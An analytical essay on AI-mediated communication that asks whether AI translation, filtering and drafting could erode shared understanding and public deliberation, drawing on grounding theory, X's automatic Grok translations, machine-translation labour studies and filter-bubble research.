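# AI-mediated communication and the fragmentation of public deliberation

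## What AI intermediaries do, and what it would mean for people to stop understanding one another

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system modifies, augments or generates messages on a person's behalf. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines the term this way and excludes talk with an assistant such as Siri, which represents nobody. Its examples were mostly modest, such as auto-correct and suggested email replies. AI systems now draft whole messages and summarise incoming ones, and several writers fear that groups that rely on these systems might slowly lose the ability to understand one another without them. Public deliberation, the exchange of reasons by which people form judgements on common questions, would then depend on AI systems, and so would the public's ability to notice and correct what those systems do.

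AI systems mediate communication between people in three ways. They translate, as when a tourist types a question into Google Translate and a shopkeeper reads it in Thai, or when the social network X translates posts automatically. They filter, as when a news app picks the dozen stories a particular reader will see. And they write on people's behalf, as when Gmail offers three ready-made replies to an email and the user sends one with a tap.

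Hancock and colleagues left filtering out of their definition of AI-mediated communication because they thought a concept that included every newsfeed, spam filter and friend suggestion would be too large to guide research. But a study of public deliberation needs to include filtering, because what people have seen limits what they can talk about. The wider term "AI intermediary" covers any AI system that stands between people and translates, filters or speaks for them. These systems differ in how much they do unsupervised and in whom they serve. Someone who taps a suggested reply has still chosen it, while someone whose agent carries on an online dating conversation may not know what the agent wrote. Most of the early tools helped senders, but Hancock and colleagues expected receivers to acquire their own. When both sender and receiver have one, a message passes through two AI systems before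 a person reads it.

They did not predict which way all this would push language, but wrote that AI-mediated communication could "further balkanize or homogenize" it. An assistant that draws its suggestions from the vocabulary of one party or firm will push the members further into it, while one that serves everybody may pull them all towards its own phrasing.

### How people come to understand one another

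Common ground is the knowledge, experience and word meanings that speakers share and know they share. The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) argued in *Grounding in Communication* that people cannot begin to coordinate without a great deal of it, and that they have to keep updating it as they talk, a process they called grounding. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and he says "yeah" before she answers "no". On their account, Alan had not managed to ask his question until Barbara had checked what she heard.

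Every contribution to a conversation therefore has two phases. In the presentation phase, A says something. In the acceptance phase, B gives evidence that she believes she understands what A meant, and A, noticing that evidence, comes to believe it too. The contribution succeeds when both believe that B has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. Because the criterion concerns what the speakers believe, they can meet it and still be wrong. It is also stricter when a misunderstanding would matter more. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70 per cent of the time, since one wrong digit ruins the call, whereas in gossip "uh huh" is enough.

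People check their understanding constantly when they talk. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reports 2,053 requests for repair in 48.5 hours of informal talk, or about one every 1.4 minutes, across 12 languages from 8 families. In every language the requests came in the same three types. A listener could say something like "Huh?", ask about one part ("Who?"), or offer a guess to confirm ("she had a boy?"). People tended to pick the most specific request they could manage, which saves the other person work. The speakers were friends and families who already had plenty of common ground. Strangers or political opponents may need more repair, or may not bother to ask for it.

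Repair also helps people develop shared labels for things. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, sat two students on either side of a screen with the same twelve cards, each showing an abstract figure, and had one direct the other to put them in order. One director tried "the person ice skating that has two arms?", using a rising tone to check whether the description was good enough. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that the speaker and the listener share responsibility for each reference. Pairs who keep talking settle on their own labels, which Brennan and Clark later called conceptual pacts. Schober and Clark found in 1989 that people who only overheard a conversation were worse than the person addressed at matching the descriptions to the figures.

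How far people go to understand one another depends on how much effort it takes. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that partners try to minimize the work they do between them. Clark and Brennan applied the principle to different media and argued that the medium determines how much effort each kind of work takes. Face to face, a puzzled look is enough to request clarification. In email the same request takes an extra exchange, so senders revise beforehand instead. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) reports that users of the forum site often start repairs, or attempts to clear up problems in understanding, but frequently leave them unfinished. An AI intermediary makes fluent wording almost effortless, which can remove the hesitations and odd word choices that would have prompted someone to ask for clarification.

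Gutmann and Thompson's *What Deliberative Democracy Means* (2004) defines deliberation by four features: citizens and their representatives give one another reasons, the people addressed can understand those reasons, the process ends in a binding decision, and the decision stays open to challenge. A justification "does not even get started", they write, if its audience cannot understand its essential content. They allow citizens to rely on experts for what they cannot follow themselves, as long as the experts explain the basis of their conclusions intelligibly and citizens have some independent reason to trust them, such as a good record or rival experts with a motive to check their claims.

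Their example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The American government had publicly cited the threat of weapons of mass destruction as a reason for war, so critics could later re-examine that reason and find it inadequate. This required many people to have heard the same claim and understood it in roughly the same way.

### Three ways of failing to understand

People who have no language in common notice the problem immediately, and a translator can solve much of it.

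Groups may come to use the same words with different meanings, a process called semantic divergence. It is hard to notice because nothing sounds wrong. In Milan Kundera's novel *The Unbearable Lightness of Being*, the lovers Franz and Sabina both know the dictionary meanings of "fidelity" and "music", but they associate the words with different experiences. They keep misunderstanding each other, and neither thinks to ask what the other means. A translator that preserves the word also preserves the misunderstanding.

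People may also have no shared facts or experiences to refer to. In another conversation that Clark and Brennan quote, a speaker mentions a "young gentleman" from the park, and the listener offers the name Joe Wright. A listener who had never heard of Joe Wright would have understood every word without knowing who the speaker meant.

Mutual intelligibility is the degree to which two groups understand each other without a translator. It can fall in any of these ways, and two groups can lose much of it while still speaking what everyone would call one language.

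### From private media to private languages

The simplest version of the fragmentation argument is about missing shared facts. Bergstrom and Ogbunu (2024) made it in Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, named after the 1998 film whose hero unknowingly lives inside a television programme. They wrote that technology companies want to put a personalised model between each user and the internet to find information and repackage it to suit that user's tastes. They imagine a devoted fan of the Ohio State football team. Existing algorithms already choose which articles the fan sees. A language model could write articles for this fan alone, perhaps with invented scandals about a rival team, because two bespoke articles are now as easy to produce as one shared one. The fan's picture of college football would then match nobody else's, not even that of other Ohio State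 fans. They conclude that if the same thing happens in politics, society becomes "utterly incapable of making fruitful collective decisions".

That last step is hasty, because fans with incompatible theories about recruiting still see the same final score, and wars and price rises affect everybody too. The argument also assumes that personalised AIs will become popular. Bergstrom and West allow in *Your Own Private Truman Show*, a lesson in an online course, that this may never happen, because people may want authenticity too much.

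*Filter Babel*, a thought experiment by a researcher at Microsoft and Cambridge (Sarkar, 2026), suggests that people who share no experiences will eventually share no meanings. Its fictional office worker, Maya, wakes to a podcast that an AI system made for her overnight. She adores a novelist no one else has heard of, because a machine invented him for her. For each of the fourteen messages in her inbox, the sender's assistant wrote a draft and hers rewrote it in the tone she prefers. At lunch, a colleague mentions a documentary about the 1996 Everest disaster. Maya has seen one too, with a narrator who sounded like her favourite voice actor, but she has no idea whether it was the same film and doesn't ask. In the evening she turns down a dinner invitation because she has nothing to talk about that anyone else would have seen. She chats instead with Lira, her companion agent, about a detective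 series that exists only for her.

Sarkar argues that everyday words get their texture from references and touchstones, so if all of Maya's touchstones are hers alone, her vocabulary only looks like everyone else's. In earlier times, people would have noticed that they couldn't understand someone like her. Language models can now translate between idiolects (individual people's ways of using language), so the conversation goes smoothly. In his view, people still need common ground, but the translation hides that need, and "conversation remains possible while shared understanding invisibly evaporates".

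Clark and Brennan's two phases help show how this could happen. Alan presents *u*, and the intermediary delivers *u′*, a version adapted to Barbara. Barbara accepts *u′* by giving evidence *e* that she has understood, which the intermediary passes to Alan as *e′*. Both now believe that Barbara has understood Alan. This meets the grounding criterion, so neither has any reason to start a repair, even if *u′* did not mean the same as *u*.

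Sarkar calls Maya's way of speaking a private language, after Ludwig Wittgenstein, but the analogy goes too far. Wittgenstein meant a language whose words refer to what only the speaker can know, such as immediate sensations, so that nobody else could understand it. He argued that no such language can exist, because even its inventor could not give the words a meaning. *Private Language* (Candlish and Wrisley 2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a personal code does not count, however obscure, since somebody could in principle decipher it. If a language model can translate what Maya says, she is speaking a code rather than a private language. This holds whether or not Wittgenstein's argument works, which philosophers still dispute. Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, sets out three readings of the argument and thinks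 that none succeeds.

Sarkar knows that Wittgenstein denied that a private language is possible, and he writes only that translation gives one "the appearance of practicability". The remaining claim is about effort, and it is more worrying because it is more modest. Maya's colleagues could learn what she means, as the model did, but with the model always at hand they would have little reason to try.

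He does not want everyone to watch the same programmes either, because people need experiences of their own to have anything to contribute. He quotes the technologist Jaron Lanier: "You have to be somebody before you can share yourself." He also doubts that personalisation must make people gullible, since an AI tutor could instead show each user the evidence that user tends to ignore. He suggests, among other things, that generative systems should sometimes show many people the same item. This would raise co-exposure, the extent to which two people have seen the same things, though he concedes that they might still interpret them differently. He has no data, but he proposes a test. Researchers would pair people whose media diets had diverged through long use of personalised generative media, let an AI mediate between them, and check whether the two drew different inferences from exchanges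 that both called successful.

Three years earlier, Venkatesh Rao's *Life After Language* (2023), an essay on his blog Ribbonfarm, had imagined people no longer sharing a language. Two AI assistants passing on a message would have no good reason to use English, he thought, when they could exchange something closer to their internal representations. People would still use human language on the "last mile", between each person and their assistant, but one person's last-mile language would not have to resemble another's. The result could be "8 billion private languages". People would keep direct speech for pleasantries and intimacy, and gesture would replace much of that. Rao said he was "curiously indifferent" to the prospect.

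Some of Rao's readers doubted it would come to that. Brian Slesinsky listed reasons why assistants might stick to English among themselves: the training data exist, rival companies' products would work together, and people could read the logs when something went wrong or ended up in court. Another reader, signing as Kay, recalled the programming language Lisp, which makes it easy for each programmer to design a personal dialect. When such code reached other people, somebody eventually rewrote it in a language with stricter conventions. These are good objections, because a common language becomes more useful with every person who speaks it. As a forecast, Rao's essay is the least plausible of the three, but it shows most clearly what complete dependence would look like.

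### The argument as a chain

In its strongest form the argument needs neither private languages nor a Maya. It needs five links.

1. AI intermediaries spread until they carry most of what passes between people. Least collaborative effort is reason enough, because a machine that drafts, summarises and translates saves work for both sides.

2. Direct contact falls, and with it the need to adjust to others. Someone whose assistant smooths every message never finds out which of her words puzzle people. Much here turns on design. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, let 711 people argue about politics in chat rooms they could leave at will; suggestions built around the user's own stance left the sorting by opinion largely unchanged, while suggestions that took in the other members' views reduced it.

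3. Usage and knowledge drift apart. Words pick up local senses that no outsider corrects, and filtered or generated media supply different facts to different groups. The link breaks if intermediaries cause homogenisation instead, a narrowing of differences in wording, style or opinion across people.

4. People come to depend on the machine to understand one another. This link feeds back into the second, since drift makes unaided conversation harder and so makes the intermediary more attractive. Ben Shaw, another of Rao's readers, imagined the day the tools fail and everyone stands around shouting symbols that nobody else can follow. He named it "semiotic collapse".

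5. Deliberation fails. Citizens can no longer tell for themselves whether an opponent's reason is a good one, or whether the opponent gave that reason at all. Dependence alone would not settle this. Gutmann and Thompson let citizens lean on experts whom they have independent grounds to trust, and a public with some way of checking its translators might deliberate through them.

The argument is strong in that it doesn't require anyone to want the outcome. Each person who lets an assistant tidy an email or summarise the news is acting sensibly, but together they erode a common ground that no one in particular maintains. However, the argument depends on five links all holding. If each has a 70 per cent chance of holding when the earlier ones do, the whole chain has about a 17 per cent chance. That figure is only an illustration, and it leaves out the shorter route that Bergstrom and Ogbunu describe,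 from the third link directly to the fifth, in which people still understand each other's speech but may have too few facts in common to decide anything together.

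## Translation: what changes when a machine stands between languages

Automatic translation connects people who could not have communicated before, so it looks at first like evidence against the fragmentation argument, which holds that direct contact between groups is falling. But translation might weaken these people's ability to check what they read and their reasons for learning each other's languages.

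The social network X is the largest recent case. It used to show foreign posts in the original language with a "Translate post" button. In June 2025, Social Media Today reports, X began replacing Google Translate with its own AI system, Grok. In late March 2026 it started translating posts automatically for Japanese and American users, and on 7 April it extended this to everyone. Users can turn it off. Other platforms are following. *Threads tests automatic post translations* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a trial in which Meta's network Threads shows Chinese, Japanese and Korean posts to its American users in English.

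### From the writer to the reader

Japanese speakers often leave out the subject and object of a sentence when the context makes them clear. Unseen Japan's *Japanese Social Media Auto-Translation* gives the example of a post that says only "finally did it" in Japanese. English normally needs a subject, so the model has to choose between "I finally did it", "he finally did it" and several others, and whichever it picks is more definite than the original. Unseen Japan says that native speakers fill such gaps almost automatically while a machine can only guess. This slightly overstates the difference, since a language model can use context too and the writer's friends sometimes guess wrong. But her friends know more about her life than a stranger abroad, who also can't tell from the translation that the model guessed.

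Machine translation can also get names wrong. Kanji, the characters that Japanese took from Chinese, often have several pronunciations, and users have seen the surname Takaichi turn into "Takai". A reader who follows Japanese news may catch that error, but others are much harder to notice. In a case involving the North American account of the game *Fate/Grand Order*, the title of the visual novel *Mahōtsukai no Yoru* came out as *Mahō Shōjo Madoka Magica*, and nothing about the sentence looked wrong because that is also a real title, from a different franchise.

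Machine translation has the most room for invention when it handles tone and slang. Yuu Kamiya, the Japanese-Brazilian creator of *No Game No Life*, complained on 1 July that X's translation feature paraphrases freely and displays things that nobody wrote. About 84,000 people liked the post. Holwerda (2026), in *Twitter's "AI" translate feature is deep into hardcore pornography*, quotes a report on Grok translations that added explicit sexual content to harmless posts. Such output is also hard to check automatically. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores with human scores for translations of memes from Russian films, and concludes that human analysis remains essential.

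The old translation button reminded readers that they were about to see a machine translation. Unseen Japan argues that many readers now don't notice the translation and take every word as the author's own. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the reader accepts a presentation that the writer never made. If she replies angrily, the software translates her reply too, and the writer has to work out whether she is angry with him or with something Grok made up.

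How often this happens is unclear. People share the funniest and most outrageous translations, which are a poor guide to the average post. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said at the worldwide launch that the translations had "improved substantially over the last couple months". He may well be right, but he gave no error rate, and on a network of X's size even a very low rate would produce many false statements every day.

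The readers who most need X's translations are the least able to tell when a translation is wrong. Kamiya could see the problem because he speaks both Japanese and Portuguese. Volunteers who subtitle anime clips for foreign fans can see it too, and they explain the jokes and rewrite puns so that they work. A human interpreter in a multilingual assembly can also stop and ask the speaker what she meant.

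### Judging a translation without knowing the language

In January 2025, when the United States seemed about to ban TikTok, more than three million English speakers moved to the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote. On 13 January it became the most downloaded app in Apple's American store. The newcomers and existing users could barely talk to one another. On 18 January the company added a translation feature that ran on a large language model.

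*Machine Translation in the Wild* (He, 2026) analysed comments under eleven official posts promoting the translation feature. After cleaning, 6,723 comments remained. Two language models classified them independently, and the analysis kept the 4,519 on which the models agreed. Of the 3,045 that expressed an opinion, 78 per cent were positive and 18 per cent negative. These figures are weak evidence of the feature's quality, because people who comment on a company's announcement of a feature they have been waiting for are likely to be pleased. The most common complaint was that the feature didn't work or that users couldn't find it.

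To test the software, people typed in greetings, single words, fans' abbreviations, Morse code, and a string of ASCII numbers that came out as "I LOVE YOU". Few tried complex sentences or a longer exchange in everyday language. People who type Morse code already know the answer and can see that the software got it right. They can't check a post in an unfamiliar language this way, and He worries that success with codes will lead users to trust the system blindly with everything else. The comments can't show whether this happened, because the study did not follow users into their conversations. But the worry has some support from an experiment by Qiu and Pym, cited in the paper, in which language learners trusted mistranslated subtitles over their own understanding.

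In a conversation, people can sometimes make up for a bad translation by asking again, though this works better for facts than for anything delicate. *Unmet Needs and Opportunities for Mobile Translation AI* (2020) reports on immigrants in the United States who used translation apps to find and keep work. One participant could use the app to communicate with a woman who kept asking her for things outside the work order, but not well enough to stand up for herself. Another brought a son to a job interview. The study had only nine participants, and the apps of 2020 were much worse than today's. But accuracy is only part of the difficulty, because refusing politely can take several turns, with each person watching how the other reacts, and passing a phone back and forth makes every turn slow and awkward.

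People who speak a second language well face a subtler version of the problem. In *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?*, Ki, Hou and colleagues (2026) introduced 234 fluent English speakers, whose first language was Spanish, German or Chinese, to eight pieces of recent internet slang, such as "delulu" and "crash out". Each participant saw the word in a social media post. One group got no help, and another got the word's page from the Merriam-Webster dictionary. The other three got help from the language model GPT-4.1, which gave one group a short definition, another a rewrite of the post in simpler English, and the third an explanation of how people use the word, with what tone and for what audience. Everyone then used the word in a message to an imaginary friend who was a native speaker, and native speakers rated the messages.

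The AI explanation helped most, and was the only kind of help that did better than no help on every measure. The simpler rewrite made people more confident but did not reliably improve what they wrote. Participants also judged whether two messages by other people used the slang appropriately, and no kind of help made a significant difference on this task. Their ratings differed from native speakers' by about 2.2 points on average, on a ten-point scale.

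The phrase "reheat nachos" shows how an AI definition can mislead a user. It means to produce a lesser version of an earlier song or album, but GPT-4.1 gave only the literal meaning, about warming up food. A participant therefore told Jo about a late pizza that seemed to have been heated twice, and the native speakers rated this message between 1 and 1.5 out of 10. Participants said the help was useful for words they half knew, but that with an entirely new term "I cannot judge whether it is correct".

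Ki and colleagues conclude that people tend to overrate how well they understand the slang. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale while native speakers rated the messages on a ten-point one. The clearest sign of overrating is that the rewrite raised confidence but not quality. The problem isn't unique to AI, since participants were most confident with the dictionary page, which improved only some of the ratings. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models, and a newer one would probably handle the nachos example correctly.

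But some slang will always be too new for the latest model, and some of it exists to mark who belongs to a group. Ki and colleagues point out that a slang term loses this function once technology makes it familiar to everyone. If so, groups that want to keep their slang private will have to invent new terms, and better translation could speed up the very changes in vocabulary it is supposed to help people follow.

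### Whether people will still learn languages

According to the OECD's *Bridging language barriers* (2023), people who speak different languages can exchange information either through a mediator, human or machine, or because some of them are bilingual. If a mediator is free and instant, fewer people may become bilingual. This would matter even if the translations were excellent, because bilinguals are the people who can check them.

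The best evidence comes from two Oxford researchers, Llanos-Paredes and Frey, who compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app. They estimated each area's adoption of Google Translate from regional interest in it. Where adoption was higher, employment of translators grew more slowly. Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of notes on the research, reports that each 1 per cent increase in the use of machine translation lowered the growth of translator employment by 0.7 percentage points.

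Llanos-Paredes and Frey also analysed millions of job advertisements, which bear more directly on whether people will learn languages. Employers in areas with heavy use of machine translation had less demand for each of the five languages studied: Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. The effect was weaker in IT and engineering. Frey suggests that advanced technical jobs still involve exchanges too complex to leave to the software.

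The correlation could run backwards, since people in an area short of translators might turn to Google Translate for that reason. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, an outside factor that changes how much people use Google Translate but has no other effect on translators' jobs, and relied only on the variation in use that this factor explains. They also ran placebo regressions, which check whether the same method finds effects where there should be none. Both supported the finding about translators. FT Chinese's *How AI has de-skilled translation* describes more recent figures consistent with this finding, in which growth in the number of American translators nearly stopped around 2010 and the number fell more recently as AI translation improved.

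This doesn't show that people have stopped learning languages, because job advertisements only measure what employers ask for. Nurses who speak Spanish still know it after a hospital stops requiring it, and many people learn a language for a partner or a country they love. The study also covers a single country, where most people already speak English, the language that many people elsewhere are learning, and most of its period came before tools like ChatGPT. The effect could be larger now that translation is better, or smaller in places where a second language is part of ordinary life.

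Enrolment in language courses would be a more direct test, but there seem to be no figures for 2025 or 2026 that separate the effect of AI translation from the effects of budgets or the spread of English. Governments can also cut language teaching regardless of student demand. Forskning.no's *I en urolig verden trenger vi folk som kan språk* (2026) reports that a study of Norway's foreign service found the country badly needs people who know languages besides English, while the education directorate was considering cuts to language subjects.

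Translation can even give people a reason to use a foreign language. Mendès France (2026), in *La traduction par IA, nouvel eldorado des radicalités en ligne*, follows Brivael Le Pogam, a French start-up founder and political influencer whose French posts Elon Musk began to answer once Grok could translate them. By October Le Pogam had started posting in English. Mendès France writes that translation had made the first contact possible and was no longer necessary. This is a single case, and Le Pogam may already have known English well. But foreign contacts are among the most common reasons for learning a language, and X's translation feature creates many such contacts. Employers, at least in the United States, probably reward language skills less than they would have without machine translation, but nobody has yet shown that fewer people speak foreign languages.

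### More contact, and more to fight about

On 26 March 2026, as X's new feature was arriving, a Japanese manga artist posted a drawing of American service members getting excited about bacon at a grill restaurant in Sasebo. It received about 24 million views, and former service members replied warmly with memories of their own. The media sociologist Masahiko Shoji cited the exchange as a benefit of the feature, because in earlier years the story would probably have stayed a small conversation among Japanese users. Shoji also expects Japanese technical research to reach foreign readers at once instead of after several years. The scale of the launch was certainly new, though Bier, X's head of product, was also promoting it when he called it "the largest cultural exchange event in history".

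Better evidence that translation increases contact comes from online shopping. *The 2020s Political Economy of Machine Translation* (2020) describes a study of eBay, which introduced limited machine translation in 2014. American exports through the site to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 17 to 21 per cent, depending on the period compared. Products that take more searching to find benefited more, which suggests that translation helped buyers search. But shopping is an easier case than political argument. A buyer needs to know what a product is and what it costs, and can check the description when the product arrives, whereas someone reading a translated argument about immigration has no such check.

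In October 2026, French- and Japanese-speaking users of X had such an argument. *Why French and Japanese X Users Declared War On Each Other* (Allen, 2026) traces how it began. People in France were protesting over living costs and education funding, about 550,000 of them on 17 October, and some of the protests turned into riots. Unrelated footage circulated with claims that immigrants were responsible. On 19 October, a Japanese account with nearly 200,000 followers shared a fabricated picture of a masked gang robbing an elderly French couple and warned that Japan would soon look the same. More than 29,000 people liked the post.

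By the next day French speakers were insulting Japan. One wrote that without manga and food the Japanese were "just Nazis", and got more than 106,000 likes. Japanese users answered with jokes about the French defeat of 1940, two of which got about 66,000 and 41,000 likes. On 24 October a French speaker's joke about the atomic bombing of Hiroshima got more than 324,000 likes. Allen holds translation partly responsible because it showed the exchanges to people who would otherwise never have seen them. Taiwanese media had reported a surge in international disputes involving Japanese users as early as April.

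None of the insults that Allen quotes depends on a mistranslation, and the French and the Japanese seem to have understood one another well. Meanings invented in translation can start fights, as Kamiya warned, but a more accurate translator would still have delivered these insults. It would also have made no difference to the fabricated picture, which needed no translation. French readers may have given most of the likes to the French posts, in which case the like counts would reflect an insult's popularity among French readers rather than how many people read it in translation.

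Hostile posts can also mislead readers about a whole country. The former television presenter Kanon Aoki argues that translation exposes foreigners to a small minority of xenophobic Japanese users and makes them seem typical. Readers who know Japan only through translated posts have little else to judge it by.

More contact between languages does not have to mean more contact between people who disagree. Mendès France thinks that radical audiences, which used to stay within their own language, can now gather around an influencer anywhere. In October Argentina's president, Javier Milei, who posts only in Spanish, shared Le Pogam's long French text about ending public broadcasting. Le Pogam claims to have gained 40,000 followers in two weeks and attributes much of the gain to X's translation. Formal models predict when communities will drift apart using the between-community contact rate, the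 share of all communication that crosses from one community to another. If cases like this are common, translation raises that rate between France and Argentina, but between the French left and the French right it may leave the rate unchanged, or lower it by giving each side more like-minded people abroad to talk to.

The effects of translation on X are hard to separate from those of the site's other features. X also began recommending posts from other languages, so a French reader now sees Japanese posts she didn't search for, from accounts she doesn't follow. And it pays popular accounts for the attention they attract. In March Bier announced that these payments would give more weight to views from an account's home region, to discourage people from stirring up other countries' politics for money. Musk cancelled the change after prominent accounts complained. Xiaohongshu's English speakers,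 by contrast, had chosen to join a Chinese network and mostly arrived curious. The friendlier mood there may have had more to do with who joined than with how the translator worked.

No controlled study of X's rollout appears to exist. One would have been possible, because Japanese and American users got the feature before everyone else, though a gap of a week or two is too short to measure anything except the first excitement. The trial on Threads offers a better chance. Meta could withhold translation from a random group of American users and compare them with the rest after some months. It would need to count cross-language replies and hostile replies separately. Suppose that one cross-language reply in fifty is hostile, and that translation increases cross-language replies from 1,000 a day to 10,000. If the proportion stays the same, hostile replies rise from 20 to 200 a day and friendly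 ones from 980 to 9,800. Users could reasonably complain that they see ten times as much abuse from abroad, even though people have become no nastier.

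## Filtering: how much of the same world people still see

Translation lets people read posts in other languages, but they can discuss only what reaches them, and filters determine much of that. Filtering is older than AI. A newspaper editor who prints thirty of several hundred stories is also filtering, but every reader gets the same thirty. The fragmentation argument is about filters that show each person different things.

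### Ranking, summarising and generating

The most familiar personal filters rank items that already exist. When someone opens Facebook, an algorithm sorts the available posts by how likely she is to click, comment or keep reading. Her neighbour gets a different selection, but she can send him a link to a post he didn't see.

Chatbots and AI search summaries go further and rewrite the items. The original articles are still public, but the reader sees a version that may leave out something important. Journalists found examples for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), a study run with 22 public broadcasters. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events "analyzed" in 2024. Researchers had investigated only 29 of the 219 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. Microsoft's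 Copilot drew on a Czech radio debate between two opposing views but mentioned only one. Someone who had read Copilot's answer would have struggled to discuss the debate with someone who had heard it.

At the last stage, the system makes an item for one person without starting from an original, like the podcast and the detective series in Sarkar's thought experiment. The stages overlap, since a chatbot answering a follow-up question may summarise an article in one sentence and compose something new in the next. They are also partly replacing one another. Reisman (2026) argues in *How to Think About Making AI and Social Media Pro-Human* that AI is starting to take over some of social media's role in filtering information.

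### Counting what two people share

To calculate co-exposure in a simple case, suppose that M items are available and that Anna and Ben each see k of them at random. Each of Anna's k items has a k/M chance of being among Ben's, so on average they share k × k/M, or k²/M, items.

If two people each see 20 items a day, chosen at random from 40, as in a town with one newspaper and an evening bulletin, they share 20 × 20 / 40 = 10 items on average. If 1,000 items are available, they share 0.4 on average, and about two pairs in three share nothing. If an AI system makes every item for one person, a million users with 20 items each have a combined catalogue of 20 million. The formula then gives 0.00002, but the real figure would be zero because nobody sees items made for anyone else.

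Real attention is much less even than this, since a few items reach almost everyone and most reach hardly anyone. If item i reaches a share pᵢ of a large public, the chance that two people picked at random have both seen it is pᵢ². The average number of items they share is the sum of pᵢ² over all items, which is smallest when every item is equally popular, so k²/M is a minimum. Suppose that five of the 1,000 items are big stories that each reach 80 per cent of people, and that people choose their other items at random. Two people then share about 3.5 items instead of 0.4, and nearly all of these are big stories.

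In the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, anyone could upload a YouTube video about any candidate, but Ishimaru drew far more views than any other candidate. *YouTube Clips and Broad but Shallow Attention to Candidates* (2026) reports that videos mentioning him drew about 990 million views, against about 440 million for Koike, who ranked second in views. There were 6,685 videos about Ishimaru and 15,335 about Koike, so the average Ishimaru video drew about five times as many views.

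People can also read about the same event in different articles. Suppose that the 1,000 items are articles about 50 events, and that Anna and Ben each read one article on each of 20 events. On average, they still share only 0.4 articles, but they share 400/50 = 8 events. They can argue about a flood even if his article blames the government and hers blames the weather. Counting shared items therefore understates how much people have in common, at least for news. It does so less for entertainment, where the item is often the event itself.

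The average overlap can also stay the same when the public splits. Suppose the public consists of two equal camps, each drawing only on its own half of the 1,000 items. Two members of the same camp then share 0.8 items on average, and members of opposite camps share none. The average over all pairs is still 0.4, but the camps no longer have any shared items on which to base deliberation.

### What feeds have in common

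TikTok comes closer to the random case than one might expect. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) compared the feeds of test accounts that performed exactly the same actions. The average similarity was 11 per cent, with a range from 2 to 28. Similarity is the number of videos both accounts saw divided by the number either saw, so two feeds of equal length with 11 per cent similarity share about one video in five. When the accounts differed in location, average similarity was 10 per cent. Nearly all the difference between feeds in that comparison therefore came from something other than location, perhaps from TikTok testing videos to see what works.

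TikTok's mode for children under 13 works very differently. *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (2025) reports that in most of its experiments more than half of the videos were the same across three accounts, and that a user might see a repeat after about three hours. Such frequent repeats suggest that the catalogue (M) is small, which raises co-exposure even if nobody intends it.

Heavy use also increases co-exposure, since doubling k quadruples k²/M. *SILC* (2026), a study of how to deliver short videos efficiently, collected about six months of viewing history from each of 100 TikTok users. Together they had seen 3.9 million different videos, or more than 200 a day each. A small share of the videos accounted for most of the plays, which *SILC* takes as evidence that users' viewing probably overlaps. This is compatible with the audit, because two people who each watch 200 videos a day may well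 have a few hits in common even if most of their viewing differs.

In *Politics on TikTok*, a Stuttgarter Zeitung study of German users, people who intended to vote for the Left Party, the Social Democrats or the Greens saw many videos from the other two. They rarely saw any from channels affiliated with the Christian Democrats, the liberal FDP or the far-right AfD. The newspaper concludes that users fall into at least two camps.

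On X the camps are just as visible, but the algorithm isn't the main cause. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected posts from American users' feeds in 2023. Conservative posts made up 9.3 per cent of the political posts in Democrats' ranked feeds, and 54.2 per cent in those of Republicans and independents. In the chronological feed, which contains only accounts the user has chosen to follow, the figures were 5.4 and 52.4 per cent. The ranking therefore showed Democrats a slightly larger share of conservative posts than the accounts they followed did. Posts in the ranked feed were also more popular, with 13,212 likes on average against 2,781 in the chronological feed, which probably gave users more posts in common. But posts by news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often in the ranked feed, so users may have had less reporting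 in common.

### The case that filter bubbles were overstated

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested whether personalised feeds on Facebook and Instagram shut people into "filter bubbles" of agreeable content and polarise them, as critics had warned for years. They gave some users a chronological feed for three months (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, and on Facebook they saw more from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. Their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

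*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 users that cut the share of posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from about 54 to 36 per cent. The cut had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Posts from sources with no clear leaning filled much of the freed space, and exposure to political opponents rose only modestly.

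They also measured what all American adults on Facebook saw. The median user got 50.4 per cent of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7 per cent from opposing ones. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. Political posts made up 6.9 per cent of what the median user saw. Exposure was lopsided, but few people were in a sealed bubble. Gauthier and colleagues note that studies of Google's search engine and YouTube also found little evidence of bubbles.

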